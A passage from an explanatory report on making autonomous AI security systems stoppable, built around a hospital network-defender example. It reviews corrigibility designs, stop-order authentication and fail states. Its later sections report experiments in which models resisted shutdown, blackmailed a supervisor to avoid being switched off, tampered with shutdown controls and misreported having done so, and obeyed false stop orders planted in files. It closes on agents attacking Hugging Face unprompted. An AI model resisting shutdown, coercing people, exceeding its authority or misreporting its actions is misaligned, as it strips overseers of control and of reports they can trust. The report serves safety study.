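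Nayebi's ranking gives the defender a reason to survive, because its task requires it, but ranks waiting for the human higher. A defender attacked when no operator is on duty would therefore wait for permission to protect itself. Nayebi also considers attackers who modify the agent, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, though people can check this for a fixed, finite period. A hospital that recovers a tampered defender would therefore be wiser to reinstall it from a clean copy than to examine it.

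The hospital can also add protections outside the defender to make up for what its design leaves out. It can configure the operating system so that only the engineer can stop the defender's process, and it can run a separate program that restarts the process after a crash. A neutral defender needs these protections more than the others do, but it has no motive to obstruct them.

### How high is the safety tax?

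Thorstad claims that some solutions to the shutdown problem sacrifice too much performance, and his one example is agents trained for neutrality. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument against paying taxes: you will either go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The flaw is that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible lifespan but doesn't consider that it could make a longer one more likely.

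In his example, a gridworld ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the designer puts more coins within reach of the longer run, the number the neutral agent loses grows without limit, but its loss as a share of what it could have collected is limited. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability gets the better one half the time, so it loses at most half. With ten lengths, it could lose up to nine-tenths.

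This loss follows from the definition of neutrality, but it isn't included in the published usefulness scores, which measure what an agent collects against the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. In one of Cullen and colleagues' tests, an ordinary language model took the more valuable coin, which required a longer run, on all 1,000 prompts, while the neutral model took it on 436, yet both received a perfect usefulness score of 1.0.

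Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They reply that the coin flips belong to settings where each choice fixes the stopping time. In the wider world, they expect a neutral agent to pursue its goals like any other agent that cannot affect its own lifespan. The hospital would then avoid most of the loss Thorstad describes, because a defender can hunt intruders well without trying to prolong its own run. But the argument is still theoretical, though they plan to test it, and it does not solve the failure of self-protection.

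The measured losses are smaller, and neutral agents sometimes did better than ordinary ones. In the first gridworld, neutral agents scored 0.90 for usefulness and ordinary ones 0.94, after about the same amount of training. On the unfamiliar gridworlds, neutral agents scored 0.74 and ordinary ones 0.67 or 0.64, depending on the training method. Ordinary agents had done better on the gridworlds they trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the neutral agents from memorising those gridworlds. If so, the advantage comes from randomness and is weak evidence of what agents lose by giving up a preference for survival. Their neutral language model took considerably longer than the ordinary one to reach full usefulness.

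Thorstad's objection does not apply to every design. Hudson's transformation provably does not reduce performance until someone requests a change, at least for an ideal agent that predicts the value of its actions correctly, and in his coding test the models pursued their goal as often as before. A real defender would have to learn what happens when it refuses a stop order, so its operators would have to let it refuse some during training. A hospital would want those refusals to happen in a simulation.

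Nayebi's design has the clearest cost, because a defender that provably always waits for the engineer can never respond first. In the earlier example, waiting for approval added £25,000 of damage to each real attack. A hospital can compare that figure with the harm it fears from a defender that will not stop. It cannot yet do this for the other designs, since nobody has measured how much they would hinder a system that defends a network. Thornley and colleagues suggest that the tax might be small for advanced agents, while Thorstad expects it to be high, but both are extrapolating from gridworlds.

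Thorstad argues more broadly that whether a precaution is worth the loss it causes depends on how likely resistance is and how much harm it would do. This favours precautions that cause little loss for a defender that can only isolate laptops, but the hospital might reasonably accept a larger loss for one that controls the records system.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers of today's leading language models rely mainly on training them to follow written principles. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly and decline work it considers unethical, but it may not resist by deception, sabotage or escape. This is supposed to hold even when Claude's own reasoning favours resistance. Anthropic accepts that the rule could prevent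 Claude from resisting in cases where resisting would have been right.

Like Nayebi's ranking, this places acceptance of correction above other aims, but a model learns the order from text and examples, without weights that guarantee it. Unlike Nayebi's ranking, it lets the model act before anyone replies. If the hospital had authorised it, a defender built on Claude could isolate a laptop at once and would still be expected to stop when told to.

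The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid its models to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. They also set a chain of command: OpenAI's rules outrank instructions from the business using the model, which outrank instructions from its users. Text a model finds in an email or a file has no authority by default. For a hospital, this works roughly like Hudson's designated channels, since a stop order hidden in an intruder's file should not count as an order.

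Anthropic's constitution also says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or otherwise taken over the chain of people it answers to, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown. This is a cautious rule for a general assistant, but a defender that followed it during a break-in would refuse to work for the intruder and also let the intruder switch it off.

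## How does stopping a security system differ from stopping other machines?

A factory lets anyone standing near an industrial press hit its emergency stop, because a needless stop only wastes some production, while a worker may lose a hand if nobody stops the press in time. A hospital cannot let just anyone stop its autonomous security system, because attackers also want it off and stopping it leaves the network exposed. Even an order from one of the hospital's own administrators may be given in bad faith.

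Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats stopping as usually safe, much as a factory does, which makes sense for a general assistant. It asks Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, partly because this "null action" is "rarely going to be harmful". It also says Claude can be less wary of an unverified message if the message asks for more caution. Tricking a chatbot into not swearing does no damage. But "stop isolating computers" also sounds like a request for caution, and a hospital's security system would help a ransomware gang by complying.

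### Checking who gave the order

The defender can mistakenly obey a false stop order or refuse a genuine one. It can't avoid both mistakes by judging whether the order sounds reasonable. Suppose the engineer sends a genuine stop order in one out of ten attacks, and the intruder sends a false one equally often. An order that arrives during an attack then has only a 50% chance of being genuine, even if it is perfectly worded.

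Now suppose the hospital adds an identity check that the engineer passes 95% of the time and an intruder passes 2% of the time. If an order passes, the chance that it is genuine is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02), or about 98%. The check also rejects the engineer one time in 20, so the hospital needs another way to stop the defender.

A common check is a digital signature, which shows that whoever signed the order had the engineer's secret key. Each order also needs a serial number or a time limit, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Even then, a valid signature doesn't show that the engineer still has sole control of the key or has good intentions.

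### What tamper protection does

Security products for laptops and servers, known as *endpoints*, already have to resist some attempts to turn them off. Many include *tamper protection*, which locks important security settings. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* explains that while the feature is on, virus scanning and behaviour monitoring stay on, updates keep arriving, and the software still acts automatically against threats. In some configurations, the feature also locks the list of files that the scanner skips. Microsoft regards attempts to change these settings as a typical sign of a larger attack, and its software alerts the organisation's security team when it detects one.

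Tamper protection allows or blocks an instruction to turn off a scanner based mainly on where the instruction came from, much like Hudson's designated channels, and not on whether turning it off is wise. The security team can turn the protection off through a central management service, but someone at the laptop generally can't. Some central tools also take precedence over others. Microsoft says a policy set in Intune, its device management service, can override a setting in its security portal.

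Microsoft offers a "troubleshooting mode" for temporary changes to one machine. An administrator with the right permission starts it from the portal. It can take up to 15 minutes to reach the machine, lasts four hours, and then restores the previous settings. The software records the settings at the start and end, and notifies the machine's user. Even in this mode, a local administrator can't turn off or uninstall the antivirus program.

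These limits suit an engineer investigating a slow laptop, but they would work poorly as an emergency stop. If the hospital's defender were wrongly isolating one computer a minute, it could isolate 15 more before the order took effect. Restoring the old settings after four hours is useful if an intruder changed them, but it would also restart a faulty defender.

Microsoft also warns that changes to protected settings "might appear to succeed but are actually blocked". The appearance of success keeps other management tools from breaking, but an engineer might think that automatic responses were off and spend an hour looking for another cause of an outage. The hospital's defender should report every refusal to the security team, even if it shows nothing on the machine an intruder may be using.

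### When the owner is locked out

Protections that stop attackers from changing a security system can also block its operators. Microsoft has published advice for security teams that can't manage a device because tamper protection blocks them. If the team briefly turns the protection off across its network, machines that are offline at the time don't receive the change. If the team removes a machine from the management service, the protection ends up on because that is the default for unmanaged devices.

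Other vendors give owners ways to regain access. Sophos' *Restore deleted devices and recover Tamper Protection passwords* explains that customers can restore a machine for 30 days after deleting it from the central console, and can look up its password for 120 days. On recent versions of Windows, they can uninstall the software without the password. Each option helps an owner recover from a mistake, but the owner then has to keep intruders from using it.

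On 29 May 2025, customers of SentinelOne, whose software detects and responds to attacks, lost control of that software for most of a working day (SentinelOne, 2025). At 13:37 UTC, an outdated control system at the company misread its network settings and replaced a table of routes with an empty one. Customers could not log in to the management console, and their own programs could not reach the service. Engineers finished restoring the routes at 20:05. Meanwhile, the software on customers' computers kept protecting them, because SentinelOne had designed it to work without a constant connection or human help.

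This design is right for defence, since otherwise an intruder could disarm the software by cutting its connection, but it also meant that the automated defence ran for hours while customers could not direct it through the console. SentinelOne reported that the protected machines had no downtime. But if the hospital's defender had wrongly isolated the laboratory that afternoon, the engineer would have needed another way to stop it.

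### What should "off" mean?

Engineers distinguish between systems that *fail open* and systems that *fail closed*. Suppose all traffic between the hospital's offices and its patient records passes through the defender. If the defender fails open, traffic continues without inspection after the defender stops, so doctors can still read the records, but an intruder may reach them too. If it fails closed, the traffic stops as well, which keeps out both the intruder and the doctors. The hospital could choose differently for each connection, letting the wards' connection to the records fail open and making the connection from the public internet fail closed.

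Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that simply switching off an advanced system may be dangerous if it runs something like an electricity network, and ineffective if it has handed work to other agents. When a system shuts down, they would like it to end its influence on the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". The defender would therefore have to stop its helper programs and give the engineer a list of the machines it has isolated and the firewall rules it has changed.

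The hospital can also choose a state between fully active and off.

| State | Response to new attacks | Machines already isolated | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, failing open | None | Reconnected | An intruder moves freely |
| Off, failing closed | Blocks all traffic through the defender | Stay isolated | Doctors lose the records |
| Monitoring only | Raises alarms | The engineer decides | Nobody reads the alarms |
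| Holding | Raises alarms | Stay isolated | Wrong isolations continue |
| Asking first | Proposes actions | Stay isolated until the engineer agrees to reconnect them | Approval comes too late |

Letting a defender that may be faulty monitor without acting is a good way to examine it, but this protects the hospital only if somebody responds to the alarms, as the Irish case showed. Microsoft's antivirus program enters a "passive mode" by default when an organisation that uses another company's antivirus enrols a machine in Microsoft's endpoint service. It becomes active again if someone removes the other product. The hospital could likewise keep a simple backup that takes over when its main defender stops, though the engineer would have to know that the backup will start acting.

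Holding seems to be the best default during an attack when the engineer suspects that the defender has isolated a few machines by mistake. It prevents further mistakes without releasing machines that may be infected, and the engineer can reconnect the intensive care unit first. If the defender has isolated half the hospital by mistake, the engineer needs a single command to reverse everything.

Thorstad ties his version of the shutdown problem to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with them. The hospital should choose these circumstances itself, because a defender that could choose its own stopped state might always pick the one that interfered least with its plans.

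Unfinished work raises a similar problem. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop partway through. A defender that is moving the records to a backup server might do more harm by stopping halfway than by finishing or undoing the move. The hospital could give it 60 seconds to do either, then have a separate program cut it off. Without that limit, the defender could keep working indefinitely by always having something left to finish.

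### When the operator is the threat

On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted the global network of Stryker, an American medical technology company, after gaining access to its Microsoft environment. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that the security company Check Point attributed the attack to Handala, a group linked to Iran. Stryker said it had found no sign of ransomware or other malware, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack* (2026). SC Media, citing the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the attackers wiped more than 200,000 devices, but CISA's alert gives no number.

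In that alert, CISA (2026) warned of attacks that misuse legitimate endpoint management software. Companies use this software to configure their computers and, when necessary, erase them, so an order sent through it can look authorised even if it came from an intruder. A security system that obeys every order it receives through the correct channel could likewise obey an intruder.

The hospital therefore has to decide whose orders the system should follow. CISA recommends giving each administrator only the permissions their job requires, using logins that resist phishing, and requiring a second administrator's approval for drastic actions such as wiping devices. This *two-person rule* works well for wiping a computer, which can usually wait, but a stop order may be urgent.

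Suppose each administrator's account has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, each administrator has a 20% chance of being unreachable on a given night, and these events are independent. Different rules then have the following effects.

| Who can stop the defender | Chance in a year that thieves can stop it | Chance on a given night that the hospital can't |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | 2% | 20% |
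| Either of two | About 4% | 4% |
| Two, acting together | 0.04% | 36% |
| Any two of three | About 0.12% | About 10% |

With a single owner, responsibility is clear, but the hospital depends on one person and one account. Requiring two specific people to agree nearly eliminates false orders, but leaves the hospital unable to stop its own defender on more than a third of nights. Requiring any two of three people to agree reduces both problems compared with a single owner. But the calculation is too optimistic if all the accounts depend on one login system, because an intruder who controls that system may be able to act as every administrator.

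The hospital could let one administrator put the defender into the holding state but require two to turn it off or restore its full authority. An intruder with one stolen account could then prevent new isolations but not release the machines already isolated. This would still help the intruder, so the system should telephone a second administrator immediately.

A malicious insider is harder to deal with because they pass every identity check. The two-person rule blocks an insider who acts alone. The hospital can also prevent secret stops by notifying people the insider doesn't control whenever someone stops the defender. The defender would still obey, but a colleague could ask why the network was left unguarded.

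### An independent way to stop the defender

None of these rules helps if the stop order can't reach the defender. The engineer needs a stop channel that doesn't rely on the defender, the main network, or any account the defender can suspend. This could be a separate computer that withdraws the defender's permissions, or a locked switch in the server room that disconnects the defender. Similarly, SentinelOne found it harder to tell customers what was happening during its outage because it had no well-known status page independent of its production systems, so it sped up plans to build one.

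Carey and Everitt's model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. This allows for a channel through which a person can shut the agent down directly, as by unplugging a robot, whatever the agent has decided. The model also covers an agent that is willing to stop but can't because helpers it created earlier keep running.

Adding another way to stop the defender also gives attackers another target. In the table, letting either of two administrators stop the defender made stopping it easier for both the hospital and thieves. A physical key prevents thieves in another country from using the switch, but not an insider with access to the server room. It is also slow if the engineer lives 40 minutes away. The hospital could keep the key with the night security guard, who would turn it after calling the engineer back on a known number.

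### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt's *shutdown instructability* is a version of corrigibility defined by what an agent does, not by its intentions. An agent has this property if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience.* It shuts down whenever the person asks it to, and so do any agents it has created.
- *Vigilance.* It ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it. They may also ask when it isn't necessary.
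- *Caution.* Shutting it down does not leave the person below a neutral level of value, on average.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably will not, on average, leave the person below the neutral level. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, the agent either continues, which is at least as good as stopping, or stops because the person asked it to. On average, the result is therefore at least as good as shutting down every time, and caution guarantees that shutting down is acceptable.

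Suppose the hospital's defender starts isolating machines on the wards during an attack. There is a 60% chance that it is right, in which case letting it continue is worth +50. There is a 40% chance that it is faulty, in which case letting it continue is worth −100. Stopping it is worth 0. The engineer can find out whether it is right or faulty by phoning the wards.

| Situation | If the defender is right | If it is faulty | Average |
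|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | +50 | 0 | +30 |
| The defender ignores the stop order | +50 | −100 | −10 |
| The defender hides the fault, so the engineer never gives the order | +50 | −100 | −10 |
| Stopping the defender would be worth −120 | +50 | −100 | −10 |

The last row shows why Carey and Everitt require caution. The engineer knows about the fault and the defender would obey, but stopping it would do more harm than leaving it on, so the engineer lets it run. The defender has made itself indispensable, perhaps without planning to. It might have replaced the hospital's old firewall rules with its own, or changed passwords so that no staff member knows them.

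The neutral level has to be chosen carefully for attacks, because stopping any useful defender during one will cause some loss. A reasonable choice for the hospital is the result it could expect from the same attack if it had never installed the defender. To meet this standard, the defender has to leave the old protections in place and the staff able to run them. Carey and Everitt also define caution as an average over all situations, which is too lenient here. If stopping the defender is worth +2 on each of 99 quiet nights and −100 on one night of attack, the average is positive, but the engineer still can't safely stop it during the attack. The hospital should require caution on every night.

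Vigilance is also hard to achieve at three in the morning. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. An engineer can easily meet the condition by always ordering a shutdown, but this gives up the defender's benefits. Better information lets the engineer order fewer shutdowns, but only if there is time to use it. The holding state can help by limiting the damage while the engineer telephones the wards.

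The definition covers obedience to a particular person's requests, so the hospital still has to guard against false orders by verifying that a message really came from that person. The definition also makes the agent safe for that person, who might be malicious. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make harmful requests and that designers will sometimes have to limit users' control.

Their proposed algorithm optimises the agent's task subject to the three conditions, so the agent must understand vigilance and caution. Both depend on what the person values. If designers could specify those values perfectly, they would need a stop order much less. The suggested way to approximate caution is to encourage actions with small or reversible effects, which is more practical for a network defender than for many other systems. For example, every isolation could expire after an hour unless the engineer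 renewed it.

### A defender that may doubt its orders

A security system that may refuse stop orders it considers false can easily find a reason to ignore genuine ones. An attack gives it grounds for suspicion, and an attempt to turn it off gives it more. An engineer is also most likely to need an emergency stop when the system has mistaken ordinary activity for an attack. If it has misread a software update as an intrusion, it may also misread the stop order as the intruder's next move, even if it has no desire to preserve itself.

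If the defender does have a motive to keep running, it can cite doubt about the stop order as an excuse that is hard to disprove. "I thought the account was stolen" might be an honest error or a rationalization that let the defender finish its task. Anthropic's constitution warns that a chain of plausible steps can lead Claude to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. During a break-in, a defender will see plenty of suspicious activity that could support such reasoning.

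Carey and Everitt describe an alternative called *shutdown alignment*, in which an agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not the person asks. This would suit a hospital whose engineer is asleep. But in one of their examples, a chatbot counts as shutdown aligned because it stops when it should, even though it manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If the user came to want simply to be obeyed, the chatbot would fail them. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent must be obedient and ensure the person's vigilance to remain safe under all such changes that leave the person vigilant.

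The hospital should therefore have a separate program, which the defender can't alter, decide whether an order to stop the defender is valid. The program would check the signature, the time limit and the number of administrators. If an order failed the check, the program would reject it and alert the security team. If the order passed, the program would stop the defender, even if the defender had strong evidence of fraud. The defender could send that evidence to a second administrator but could not delay the stop while waiting for a reply.

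Under this rule, a thief who passes the check can turn off the defender even when it has correctly identified them as a thief. Anthropic accepts a similar loss when it says that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's more dangerous attack. The hospital can reduce its loss by ensuring that a single stolen account can only put the defender into the holding state, and by keeping a backup that the same account can't stop. But if the hospital lets the defender overrule a valid order in exceptional cases, the defender will also decide which cases are exceptional.

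## Do current AI models accept being shut down?

Today's language models usually stop when someone tells them to. How reliably they stop depends on the model, the wording of the order and the work it interrupts. In laboratory tests, models have failed to stop in anywhere from zero to about 95% of runs, but the tests at the two extremes measured quite different things.

### A shutdown warning during a maths test

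Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known experiment and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. ScienceAlert reports that they tested 13 models, including some from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Thorstad, each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

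The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad is not surprised by this, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The experimenters then told the models to comply with a shutdown. This reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". A hospital could easily add that sentence to its defender's instructions, but it would have to know in advance that the milder versions were not enough.

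### Confusion or a motive to continue?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected in 2025 that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths and that the way to comply was to keep requesting the next problem. These additions eliminated resistance in all three models they tested, Thorstad reports. The models still did not resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

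In the team's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance with shutdown depended heavily on how it was instructed. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs with no instruction about shutdown, in 84% with a simple instruction to allow it, and in all 1,000 runs with the clarified instruction. The 7% figure makes the model look worse than it was, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in its answers early. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and that estimate applies only to that prompt in that test.

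The models' written reasoning also suggested confusion. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. In another version, the order to shut down came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time, whereas a model with survival as a goal in itself should have resisted then too.

The effect of clarifying the prompt is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but it does not resolve the theoretical worry. The argument from instrumental goals requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, not a wish to survive, and these models resisted while they had such a task. The clarified prompt added an instruction that outweighed the task, which suggests that current models give a clear instruction more weight than an unfinished task. This is reassuring for operators who have written such an instruction,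 but those who have not foreseen the conflict must rely on the model's guess. A replication on BlueDot's blog left open whether greater pressure or a different shutdown mechanism could bring the resistance back even when the instructions are clear.

In a 2025 experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. An unfinished task does not fully explain this behaviour, because most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and faced only replacement. However, the scenario gave the model both a threat of shutdown and material for blackmail, and a model may have treated it as fiction. The experiment shows that a model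 can produce such a plan, but it provides little evidence of how often one would in ordinary work.

### Stop orders during ordinary work

In ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a stop order, and asked a model to continue from there. This avoided inventing a new story for each test. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands), and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They tested seven models with six differently worded orders at ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

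A model ordered to shut down could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first ask a separate program to check the order's digital signature. Biyani and colleagues counted it as disobeying if it postponed, refused or tried to carry on working. The models disobeyed 0.8% of orders on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

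These rates make the models look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or garbled ones. Those replies matter to an engineer because they do not stop the defender. On Terminal-Bench, the models gave a valid stop command in 90.3% of tests, so nearly one stop order in ten failed for some reason.

The rates are still far below those of the maths test, but that does not show that models have become more obedient. The two experiments used different models. In ShutdownMod, the model also receives a direct order, whereas in the maths test it received a warning that its own next step would shut it down. ShutdownMod gives the model no shutdown mechanism to tamper with.

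Whether models obeyed depended heavily on how the order was worded. In a smaller set of runs without signatures, models failed to obey 31.1% of Terminal-Bench orders that told them to stop because they had used 95% of their token budget (a limit on how much text they could process), but only 3.1% of orders that cited an emergency halt by a human overseer. Some models treated the budget message as a reason to hurry. The open model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." The hospital's engineer should therefore send a plain order to stop, without a reason that sounds like a deadline.

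Biyani and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons that non-compliant models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the order suspicious in 38.6% of these replies and put the task first in 22.0%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the model agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but used the command for postponing. That looks like a mistake rather than resistance, but a defender that made this mistake would keep running.

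Doubt about who sent the order cannot explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had received confirmation from the separate program that the signature was valid. In one test on SWE-bench, Kimi K3 confirmed that an order was genuine and then postponed the shutdown, saying that it had finished a repair but not submitted it. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive, but this one matches what the theory predicts.

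### Does checking the signature help?

Biyani and colleagues ran the same orders on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without signatures, so the models could not verify who had sent them. They also hid false stop orders in files and query results that a model would read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The right response to these was to keep working. Their main comparison counts undecided replies as failures only in the runs without signatures, so the share of orders each model obeyed is a fairer measure.

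| Model | Genuine orders obeyed, with a signature check | Genuine orders obeyed, without one | False orders obeyed, without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
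| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |

Without a signature check, models that readily obeyed genuine orders tended to obey false ones too. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted orders, so an intruder could probably have stopped a defender built on it by leaving a message in a file. Qwen ignored every false order but also failed to obey nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek did fairly well on both counts.

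Offering a signature check made six of the seven models more obedient. DeepSeek became less obedient, and a fifth of its replies with the check contained no valid decision, so the check may have confused it. The main runs contained only genuine orders, so they do not show whether the check would help a model reject a forgery. It may not help GPT-5.6 Sol, which obeyed 99.7% of the signed orders on Terminal-Bench but asked for the signature to be checked in only 6.9% of tests. A hospital using this model would therefore have another reason to leave verification to a separate program.

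### When the permitted route is blocked

An agent can resist shutdown by disobeying an order or by interfering with the controls before anyone gives one. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent had to finish analyses before its virtual machine was due to go offline, and could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it had to continue a software release during maintenance, and could pause or override the maintenance controls. Other tasks did not involve shutdown, such as one where the agent could take another team's budget.

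The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This figure covers all seven tasks and includes some runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it does not measure how often models resist shutdown. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time to see what affected how often models took a shortcut instead of the permitted route. When the permitted route worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the permitted route was blocked, they took it in 37. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no effect. In most of the cases that a later review confirmed as task-directed, the model had tried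 the permitted route first. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, and the models' behavior looks more like that of an employee who bends a rule when the proper procedure fails.

In a small follow-up on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the permitted route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and also to 4 of 18 when they were instead reminded of the policy. A hospital's defender should likewise have a way to report that a limit prevents it from doing its job. Eighteen runs are too few to say how much this would help, and the models still took some shortcuts.

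The experiment also shows why the hospital should not rely on the defender's own reports. In one run where the rules allowed changes to the shutdown controls, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed them and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, but an engineer who believed the report would be misled either way.

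### How much do these experiments prove?

*The Law of Stop* cites the experiments by Schlatter, Lynch and others as demonstrations that a capable agent can act to defeat the mechanisms meant to halt it. Thorstad, whose concern is resistance during a catastrophe, gives four reasons for caution about the maths test:

- The models were not doing any significant harm when they resisted.
- It was a single study of a single task.
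- Most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. He thinks most of the results from the other 12 could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the DeepMind follow-up.

Most of these objections don't refute Schlatter and colleagues' modest conclusion that resistance can arise, and can be difficult to eliminate, in some leading systems and some situations. Their best answer to the objection about clarity is Grok 4's 67%, because the instruction in those runs said explicitly that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The DeepMind team tried these prompts in its own test and found them less effective than its own wording. Both groups may therefore be right: better wording can remove the behaviour, but an instruction that its writers believe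 is clear may still not work.

Thorstad's objection to relying on a single task is weaker now that ShutdownMod and *Instrumental Choices* have added evidence from many more. The newer results partly support him, since most models comply most of the time. But they also suggest that the problem isn't limited to one unusual model. Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini all failed in some settings, while the newer Grok 4.6 obeyed nearly every signed order.

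The models' refusal to stop solving maths problems may be weak evidence for a forecast of catastrophe, because they might well have stopped if they had understood that they were hurting people. But the test may understate the risk for a hospital, because it also gave the models little reason to think that stopping would hurt anyone. A defender halfway through containing ransomware has a much better argument for continuing, and might use it against an engineer who has good reason to stop it.

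Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98, while SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a reference set of real conversations. Models disobeyed slightly more often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, but less often than on Terminal-Bench, so the results don't clearly suggest that models behave well only when a test is obvious. The scores also reflect only the judges' assessments, not whether the tested models recognised a test.

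### Does resistance rise with capability?

Later results do not continue the pattern from the maths test, in which the three most capable models resisted most. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain order to stop, with no signature check, during 50 software repairs. Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78% of cases and the larger Qwen 3.8 27B in 6%. DeepSeek's V4 Flash failed in 20% and V4 Pro in 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 8%, while its successors Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never failed. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which failed in 44%.

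These comparisons suggest that more capable models can be better at following a stop order, perhaps because they understand it better or because developers trained them more thoroughly. They do not show that capability itself makes a model safe. With only 50 tests, a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%. A perfect score on one order also may not carry over to another: Fable 5 never failed in this comparison, but on Terminal-Bench without signatures it failed to obey 70% of the token-budget orders.

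ShutdownMod also cannot detect an agent that manipulates its operator into never giving a stop order, a kind of resistance that a more capable agent might prefer. Biyani and colleagues point out that such an agent would score as fully compliant. They test only goals that the model receives in its instructions, not any it may have acquired in training. Stronger models' better scores are therefore an encouraging sign that they obey stop orders, but don't show whether they would try to prevent those orders from being given.

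No model in these experiments had to defend a network against an intruder. The most similar case is in ShutdownMod, where the model is told that there is a production incident and that it must stop so that others can use its resources. On Terminal-Bench, even with a signature check available, Qwen disobeyed this order in 27.5% of tests, compared with 3.5% for a plain request to stop. Across all seven models, the models called the order suspicious in 70.7% of their non-compliant replies to it. A model defending a network during a break-in would have more reason to be suspicious. It may also control the accounts that its operator uses to send stop orders, which no model did in these tests.

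## What happened when AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

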